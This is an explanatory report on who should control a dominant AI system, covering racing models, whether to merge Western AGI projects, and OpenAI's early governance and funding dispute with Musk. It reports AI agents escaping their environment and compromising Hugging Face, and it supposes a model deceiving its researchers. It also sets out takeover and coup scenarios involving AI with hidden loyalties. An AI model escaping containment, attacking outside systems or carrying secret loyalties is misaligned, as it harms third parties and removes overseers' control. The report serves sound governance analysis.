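# Who should control a dominant AI: nonprofit, company or government, and whether one dominant system would concentrate influence

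## What it would mean for one body to control the only highly capable AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. If one developer built AGI long before the others, it could end up with a dominant system, meaning an AI so far ahead that no rival can replace it or check its owner. One of the older questions in AI governance, the field that studies who makes decisions about AI and under what rules, is who should control such a system, and whether anyone should. The usual candidates are a nonprofit organisation, an investor-owned company, a national government and a group of governments.

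The kind of body that controls an AI and the number of rival systems are separate matters, though people debating who should be in control often conflate them. A nonprofit with no competitors may have more power over everyone else than a profit-seeking company with five. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that when several companies sell comparable AI, a company that declines to build a harmful product gives up revenue, and a competitor may supply it instead. If there is only one company, its decision alone determines whether the product is available. Influence is then more concentrated, because fewer independent bodies can shape what happens.

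### Owning, deciding, using and inspecting

"Control" covers several powers that different people can hold. Ownership is a claim on a developer's profits and assets, usually through shares. Decision rights are the formal power to decide what an AI is trained to do, which uses it is sold or refused for, and who it is withheld from. Access concerns who may use the AI, how capable a version they may use, and on what terms. Oversight is the power of people outside the project to see what it does and to stop or correct it.

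Suppose pension funds in a dozen countries own most of the shares in the firm with the only highly capable AI. The founders hold a small class of stock with extra votes, so they choose the board and, through it, what the firm trains its model to do. The host country's trade ministry decides which foreign customers may use the model at full strength. A public inspectorate tests each version and can order the firm to withdraw it. One could argue that any of these four groups controls the AI.

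The founders' position in that example is common in practice. Bostrom imagines three classes of stock that all carry a claim on profits but have one, ten and 1,000 votes a share. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 1,001 of the 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would outvote everyone else with about 0.1% of the stock.

A project's legal form settles some of these matters in advance. Most leading developers operate under American law, where the main forms differ as follows.

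| Form | To whom the people in charge owe a legal duty | Who can remove them | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | The organisation and its stated purpose; it has no owners | Usually the other directors; a court, if the state attorney general sues | Gifts, grants, fees and any business it owns |
| Investor-owned company | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, according to the votes their stock carries | Sales of shares, loans and customers |
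| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | The company and its shareholders, but directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects | Shareholders, as in any other company | Sales of shares, loans and customers |
| Government project | The public, through the constitution and statute | The elected leaders who appointed them, and voters at one remove | Taxes and public borrowing, with the legislature's approval |

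A public benefit corporation (PBC) is closer to an ordinary company than its name suggests. Bostrom expects the form to give a board more freedom to put ethical aims ahead of profit, but says ordinary American boards already have considerable freedom to do this. He also lists lawsuits by foreign governments among the ways to hold a PBC to its mission. But Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only lets shareholders with a minimum stake bring such suits. A foreign government would therefore have to buy stock before it could sue, and members of the public can't sue merely because the charter promises to benefit them.

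The need for money can override everything else in the table. Bostrom writes that the leading developers need hundreds of billions of dollars in capital, which few donors or lenders can provide. A project in that position may come to depend on a single sponsor, meaning a funder, firm or state whose money, computers or permission it cannot do without. A sponsor with no vote or board seat could still end the project by withdrawing its support.

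### How a lead could become dominance

Most accounts of how one developer might get far ahead of the others begin with AI that does AI research. The developer builds a model that can do the work of its research staff and runs many copies of it. The copies design a better model, which does the research even faster. Researchers call a rapid version of this loop an intelligence explosion. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

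The loop could turn a small lead into a large one. If two projects are six months apart and progress at the same pace, the leader stays six months ahead. But if the leader's model makes its research ten times faster, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace in the six months the rival needs to reach the same point. The rival then gets its own tenfold boost, but it starts five years behind, and by then better models may have sped up the leader's research again.

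In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note he presents as work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill considers who would control a highly capable AI. He assumes developers will know how to make an AI reliably do what they intend. Somebody must then write the document that sets out how the AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. The obvious choice is to let the project's governing board settle anything unclear in the document and decide whether to change it. The board would then control the AI and, by default, the more capable systems the project went on to build.

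If the intelligence explosion were large enough, the board would also have what MacAskill calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. He imagines a project that automates more than 99 per cent of the economy, raises its own army very quickly, disarms the other military powers without bloodshed and uses sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. He concedes that this is speculative. The project would decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI and let anyone with a copy run it.

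In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A technological breakthrough could lead to one if it gave an agency a decisive lead, which the agency could then use to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depends.

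Bostrom does not treat a singleton as bad in itself. It could end arms races, which independent states may be unable to do, and prevent a scramble for resources in space. But a bad singleton would lack the pressures that can correct a badly run country, which loses ground to competitors, loses people to emigration, may face intervention by its neighbours, and can learn from better-run societies. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last for ever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nations to international bodies. This is weak evidence, since many empires broke up over the same period.

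### Who could check the leader

An organization could control the only highly capable AI without controlling the world. A company, for example, could still answer to a state with police and an army. For this reason MacAskill, in the Forethought note, thinks a private company is the least likely of the candidates to become a world government. Its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government's own project has no such authority above it, but foreign states could threaten war, or withhold parts that chip factories need, until the leading country shared its model weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain than one country, because it would have more force, might include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer outside adversaries.

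He nevertheless recommends the consortium. He reasons that if the first project is going to become a world government, it should begin as a body designed to hold political power, and corporate boards have been neither designed nor tested for that. A chief executive with an obedient AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board held firm, the company's largest shareholders would in effect govern the world. Several governments together could at least resist one member that turned authoritarian.

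MacAskill would restrict membership to democracies and make the arrangement temporary. He would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, so that no member could take over by creating many digital citizens, and set the shares so that small states did not get a disproportionate say. He admits that fixed shares could become far out of proportion to population. Non-member countries would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack.

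The exclusion of other countries is the most contestable part. MacAskill doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy to work, which is a fair practical point. He also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. That argument measures representation on a logarithmic scale, which a citizen of an excluded country has no obvious reason to accept. MacAskill claims only that the world-government scenario makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be. Bostrom leans the other way on the choice between company and state. He thinks that a company and a government that can each block the other may carry less risk of extreme concentration than a project inside the security services.

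### What would interrupt the process

The argument depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, how long it would last and how far the leading project could manage without outsiders. Forethought's note rates some kind of intelligence explosion as fairly likely. MacAskill says only that current evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, and dominance would require something close to that.

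Bottlenecks could slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because research needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time. A thousand copies of an AI that is brilliant at research may still have to wait for the same computers. Rivals could also catch up through published results, staff who change employers and products that competitors can study. MacAskill allows for a future in which both happen and existing governments adapt to AGI without much difficulty.

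Theft would immediately end a monopoly if the thief copied the model's weights and had enough computers to run it, because the thief would then have the same model as the owner. But the thief would get only that version, while the owner would go on to build the next. The stolen copy might restore parity in a slow race, but it might be out of date within weeks in a very fast one.

Foreign suppliers could restrict a leader's access to computing power, as MacAskill suggests, but a government could also use such restrictions to create a leader. Bostrom describes how a state that wanted a sole developer could restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, waive antitrust enforcement so that the favoured company could buy its rivals, or license only that company. A company could become dominant this way without an intelligence explosion if a government believed that a race between developers was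 more dangerous than a monopoly.

### Where the leading developers stand

No developer had a dominant system in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs the same tests on models from all the main developers, combines nine of those tests into a single score covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The top three developers' best scores that autumn were as follows.

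| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| 28 October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| 18 November | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |

Google went from third place to first overnight (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's figure is approximate because *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives it as a five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra. A day after that report, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed Google third, four points behind the leader.

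Gaps had closed quickly earlier in the year too. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of every other developer in June, but OpenAI had drawn level by September, though on a revised set of tests. No model was best at everything. In the October results, five developers, including Meta and the Chinese maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each came first on at least one of the nine tests. Models with published weights trailed further behind.

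These figures are good evidence that nobody is selling a dominant system, but weaker evidence about what developers have in private, because a testing firm can score only the models it can run. When Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place, Google was offering it only to selected users. A developer whose AI had begun to speed up its own research might not offer it to anyone.

### Four questions for every case

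While several developers stand this close together, a customer whom one of them refuses can go to another, and so can an engineer who dislikes how the company is run. Under a dominant system neither could leave for anything comparable, and much more would depend on the arrangements inside the controlling body and on the state above it, if there is one. Four questions apply to each arrangement, real or proposed:

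1. Who decides what the AI is used for?
2. Who gets access to it, and on what terms?
3. Who can inspect it, and can they stop or correct what they find?
4. Who can remove the people in charge?

Ownership is not on the list because shares without votes give their holders little besides money, and the fourth question covers shares with votes. Written rules are least reliable for answering that fourth question. A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to do so in practice, because the staff, the lenders or the only sponsor would leave too.

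## One merged Western project compared with several competing ones

Governments can deliberately change the number of rival systems. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the United States to build AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) deals with the extreme version, in which the government merges all AGI development into one project that it directly controls. Experts disagree about how likely this is.

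In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether to merge Western AGI projects, so that only one organisation in the West trains the most capable models from scratch. Several companies working under strict common rules would still count as several projects. Hadshar and Davidson examine how a merger would affect racing between developers, concentration of power, and security against theft. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are much more confident that the overall effect is unclear than that it would be harmful.

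### The race between Western developers

A company with competitors close behind it has a reason to spend money and computing time on speed rather than safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this risk.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

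Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ sets how much skill matters. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins one time in n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where the team wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

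s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team benefits from giving up another percentage point of safety. Its chance of winning would rise by a point, which is worth half a point to it, but the risk would also rise by a point in the half of cases where it wins, an equal loss. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

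The model gives a lone team zero risk of disaster because it assumes that teams cause disasters only by choosing to skimp on safety, and a lone team has no reason to hurry. A real monopoly could make an honest mistake, or rush because a president wanted a result before an election. The model therefore supports the claim that rivalry adds danger more strongly than the claim that a monopoly would be safe.

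Reducing enmity between teams can also lower the risk, even without a merger. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five teams falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and joining projects together.

What the teams know about one another changes the result too. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

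| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4, e = 0.5 | Five teams, µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. In every case, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

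*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

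In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated the effect of each extra competitor in one scenario. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. The estimates cover the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

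| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One research limit that binds all developers | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent risk for three developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these levels are illustrative. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead, the common limit lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. In Gan's formula, a developer with no rivals has the same incentives as developers under the limit, so the last row also applies to a merger.

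The model therefore supports a binding rule as much as it supports a merger. Hadshar and Davidson likewise think regulation could curb racing between several companies. They add that companies also compete to look responsible, and so may publish safety research, scrutinise one another's systems and build safer products for customers who can tell the difference. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even make firms too slow to enter the market, because each would like to learn from its rivals' experiments first. Teams inside a merged project might also race each other.

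But no binding limit on speed existed in late 2026. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September, committing to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and does not limit their speed. If only one of three developers slowed to the pace of the common limit, the risk in Gan's model falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Supporters of a merger can fairly object that its critics compare it with regulation that nobody has passed.

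### One decision to pause, one place to inspect

Hadshar and Davidson consider the period between human-level AI and superintelligence the most important time to be able to slow down, because AI first threatens human survival then and safety research is especially valuable. If researchers in a single project found that their model was deceiving them, the director could halt training immediately and spend a year on the problem, whereas a company with four rivals would fall behind if it did the same.

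The heads of two competing AI companies have said they would prefer to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and work out when two rivals would stop advancing their technology. In their model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A monopolist stops when the percentage gain in profit from a further step no longer exceeds the added risk of losing everything. Two rivals never stop earlier than a monopolist would. If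 each can see at once that the other has stopped, there is also an upper limit on how far they go, and in several versions of the model that limit is close to the monopolist's stopping point.

The result changes if news of a stop travels slowly, because both firms may then never stop, which makes disaster certain. Low trust has the same effect, because a firm that thinks its rival will race regardless has no reason to hold back. The advantage of a merger therefore depends on how well rivals can watch and trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues found knowledge dangerous because a firm that sees a rival close behind has reason to hurry, whereas in this model firms watch for a rival stopping, which gives them reason to stop too. Even the monopolist in this model stops when it suits its own profits, which could be too late for everyone else.

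*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers firms that can slow down as well as stop. In it, two equally advanced firms both pause while their AI is only somewhat more capable than safety research can handle, but they race once the gap is too large, so voluntary restraint would fail when it is most needed. But partial pauses do happen without a merger. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

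Another argument for a merger is that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of disaster. If each project had an independent 10 per cent chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the risk would be 10 per cent with one project and 41 per cent with five. This argument assumes that a single escape would be catastrophic. Defenders of several projects answer that a single success might prevent catastrophe, because the first company to find a reliable way to control AI could share it, or leave the others with no excuse for failing to control theirs. That answer is more convincing while AI is too weak to do irreversible harm, because a company that had solved the problem could do little about a superintelligence that had already escaped a rival's control.

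A single merged project would be easier to inspect in some ways. A government with 50 qualified inspectors could send them all to one site, where they would have only one set of training records to learn. The project would also have no Western competitor to hide its methods from. But the inspectors could no longer ask engineers at rival firms what to look for, and they would have no comparable system to check what the project's staff told them against.

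### China's response

Merging the Western projects would end competition among them, but the merged project would still compete with China. Combining all Western computing power should lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can pause without falling behind. A merger might therefore reduce racing overall, even though it would speed up American work.

Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why this might not happen. China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. A large public project might become bureaucratic and lose the new ideas that separate companies produce. The Chinese government might obstruct the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. American leaders might waste any lead that remained, because after promoting the merger as a way to beat China, they would struggle to justify a pause.

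Their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports that guess by arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. It rejects the common view that racing is each country's best move whatever the other does. The Trump administration disagrees, and Axios quotes a Treasury statement that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

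An administration that believed this would get little of the safety benefit of a merger. In Gan's model, the risk is 47 per cent if a common limit can delay AI by at most 12 months, and 6 per cent if there is no cap on the delay. All of this involves guessing how Beijing would react. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China may lack the chips to keep up, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead and make a pause easier.

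### Security against theft

One project would have fewer security systems that could fail than five companies would. It would also have a bigger security budget than any one of them, and access to the protection the government gives its own secrets.

A merged Western project would be a more attractive target. The merger would signal that the American government thought AGI decisive, so serious attacks might begin earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project also has more staff and buildings, which give spies more ways in. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, and companies with enough revenue at stake would have good reason to comply.

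The effect probably depends on who the thief is. Criminal groups would find it harder to steal from one well-defended project, and a merger would give them little extra motive. China could mount a serious attack, and a merger would give it more reason to. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from getting them. They say they are not security experts, and they list this among the main ways they could be wrong. If governments could secure one project but not several, the case for merging would be much stronger.

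### How a merger concentrates influence

Suppose an AI developer trained its models to favour its own interests when they advised ministers or summarised the news. If it had competitors, their engineers would have the skill to discover this and a commercial reason to publish it. If the developers had merged into one project, most people with that skill would work for it. The project would also hold the resources previously divided among the separate developers, and would no longer have to convince customers that its models served them better than a competitor's.

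Access would probably shrink as well. Competing companies sell good models widely and cheaply because their customers can go elsewhere. A monopoly could keep its best model for itself or charge a price that few could pay. Competition doesn't guarantee access. Google limited its release of Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, but the customers it turned away lost little because rival models were nearly as good. Hadshar and Davidson think the stakes will be much higher with future AI, which may let the people who have it shape their lives in ways nobody can today.

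They also expect the project and the government to become less independent of each other. The American government will work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but it has limited attention and only one president, so it can involve itself much more deeply in one project than in six. This closeness would give the project state resources and leave the government without an outside body that might resist it. If there were several developers and an administration pressed one of them to do something improper, that company could refuse without the whole country depending on the outcome.

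The effect of a merger depends on what would have happened without it. If one company was going to pull far ahead anyway, merging would make less difference.

Concentration also raises the danger of a coup, an argument Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed in 2025. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI that can do their work could weaken that check, especially if only a few people had access to the most capable systems or if someone had secretly built loyalty to themselves into those systems. Hadshar and Davidson argued in 2024 that a merger would make both more likely, because no rival would have comparable AI and fewer outsiders could detect a hidden loyalty.

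*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to rule the world and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt allows that a single project may be the best option available. But he thinks people who live at the mercy of one organisation lack something important even if it treats them well, as a slave with a kind master does.

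Cotton-Barratt also suggests how power corrupts. People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer feels that pressure and may stop hearing bad news. An organisation that expects to become very powerful will also attract people who want power. He offers this as a working picture, without evidence from actual organisations. It implies that three leading projects would be considerably safer than one, since each could punish the others' misconduct and all would have to compete for customers. He still worries that they might collude.

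### Rules that could restrain a single project

Supporters of a merger could accept these objections and propose rules to limit the project's power. One such rule would let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, so that no single seller could cut a customer off. But every seller would still depend on the project, which would decide when to release a model, what to charge for it and whether to hold back a better one. A seller that fell out with the project would have no other supplier. Cotton-Barratt would want great care taken over who decides whether sellers are treated equally.

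Hadshar and Davidson also mention restricting the project's right to make money, pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These restrictions cover the ways ordinary companies buy influence. They would do less to limit the influence of a project that the armed forces and the tax office couldn't work without, because officials would come to it without being lobbied.

A more ambitious proposal separates training from selling. One body would do nothing but train base models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) and test them for catastrophic risks. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would turn them into products and sell access. Because the trainer would have no services of its own, it couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or favour its own services over others. There would also be no race within the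 West to train more capable models.

This split addresses commercial power better than the power gained by using AI to improve AI. The trainer would want to use AI agents for its own research, and those agents might be far more capable than anything it had shared. It would also choose what behaviour to train into the base models, and the sellers might be unable to detect or remove it. Without products to sell, the trainer would need other funding. If the state provided it, the trainer would have the weakness of depending on a single sponsor.

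Hadshar and Davidson reply that all these rules are a matter of policy. A company with rivals sells widely because it would fail otherwise, while a merged project would do so because a law or contract required it. Governments can change laws, perhaps under pressure from the project itself. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring the rules, and in 2024 they had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

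The reply is persuasive, but it overstates how durable competition is. Governments can end competition by waiving antitrust law or restricting rivals' access to chips. A developer that pulled far ahead through an intelligence explosion would have no competitive reason to sell its best models, however many rivals it had started with. Still, five companies facing a forced merger would have something to lose, so they would hire lawyers and talk to the press. If a merged project broke its licensing rules, the main victims would be sellers, who might not object because they would still need its next model.

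### Between one project and many

Some people favour a merger because they think one is coming anyway and it would be better to design a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow if a merger were inevitable, but doubt that it is. Rising training costs will push developers to combine, but antitrust law discourages monopolies, and if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also get involved through contracts and partnerships that leave several companies in place.

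They worry more that one developer will become dominant without any merger. To prevent this, they would require the leader to accept outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI, and to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It would also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. These sales would limit how far rivals could fall behind, but nobody can yet say how much a tenfold gap would affect the relative abilities of superhuman systems.

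A government could also reduce the number of developers to a few rather than one. In the University of Chicago article, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, because firms with few rivals may spend extra resources on safety as well as speed. She and her co-authors also see merit in a public project that puts safety first and encourages private firms to be more careful.

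In Gan's figures, going from five developers to three lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, from three to two by another 22, and from two to one by another 47. The final merger therefore helps most with racing, but it also removes the last rival that could expose the project's misconduct or take its customers.

Two or three developers under a binding limit could get much of the same benefit and still check one another. Hadshar and Davidson mention one such limit, under which developers would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. Both this system and a merged project would need a competent government to run well. They therefore expect good versions of both to be possible in the same circumstances, and they think whether the version is good matters more than the number of projects.

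## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: a nonprofit that needed a sponsor

A nonprofit has no owners, but a donor or partner it can't replace may gain as much influence as an owner. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had this problem for its first eight years, when it depended first on one rich donor and then on one large company. The case is unusually well documented because the donor's later lawsuit made the founders' private emails and notes public.

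### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would earn startup-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Their exchange is among the court exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

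The founders feared Google because it had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab, the year before. Two other co-founders, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman, later reminded Musk of his worry, which they shared, that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In June 2015 Altman told Musk that the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest version of the future. If that plan worked, one developer would still be in the lead, and everyone else would rely on its nonprofit form to make it share.

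OpenAI (2024) published much of the founders' later correspondence in a post defending itself against Musk. In November 2015, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit with a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to that rule. Musk thought an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. The founders went ahead with the nonprofit and announced it in December.

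### What the donors promised and paid

Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* by the legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's own figures for what it received: less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total is about $135 million, roughly a seventh of the pledge. Figures for Musk's donations differ slightly. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, while AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million.

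OpenAI relied on Musk's money more at the time than the final totals suggest. On OpenAI's figures, he gave no more than a third of the total. But Brockman's notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk's complaint that he hadn't expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash. Musk had thought he would be one donor among several, but other people whose names were on OpenAI's website hadn't contributed.

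By then the founders had also learned how expensive AGI might be. The AI they were training to play the video game Dota 2 needed far more computing power than they had expected. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why a small lab could no longer keep up. A large computer cluster had once only let its owner run more experiments at once, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive.

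In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and he estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed up to $150 million for 2018 alone, about as much as all its donations put together.

### The 2017 dispute over control

Both sides agree that the founders discussed a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. After a meeting that July, Brockman wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. A week later Brockman proposed three stages to Musk: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and building hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, for which he gave no date.

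The founders then disagreed about who would run the company. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he proposed a board on which the first investors, among whom he would hold a supermajority, could appoint four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, because the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16, his four seats would give him 25 per cent of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

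The rules for changing the board made that promise hard to rely on. All but one of the directors would have to approve any new director, so once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked expansion beyond seven for as long as he liked. Removing a director required the same vote, so Musk and one ally could have blocked his own removal. He did say that he was very tired when he wrote the email and that the terms were approximate.

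Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September. They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. He had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the role. They feared he would keep his control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he wished, since they could choose a different one.

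Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company on track to build AGI would be much more important than any individual in it. They also had doubts about Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

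Musk answered nine minutes later. He said he would give OpenAI no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. They could either continue with the nonprofit or do something on their own. He didn't need anyone's vote to withhold his money. The board could have outvoted him on any board decision, but it had no other donor who could quickly replace him.

Musk's lawyers describe the same events differently in the court filing that OpenAI quotes. They say Musk insisted that any new company support the nonprofit's mission and that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic, and that his co-founders then secretly decided to set up a for-profit company. Their best evidence is Brockman's journal. In November 2017 he wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong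 to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts from the same notes. In the September call that Musk's lawyers cite, he actually asked how to turn the nonprofit into an essentially philanthropic company. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose that month. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk accepted at trial that he had supported a for-profit company, but said he objected to letting it overshadow the nonprofit.

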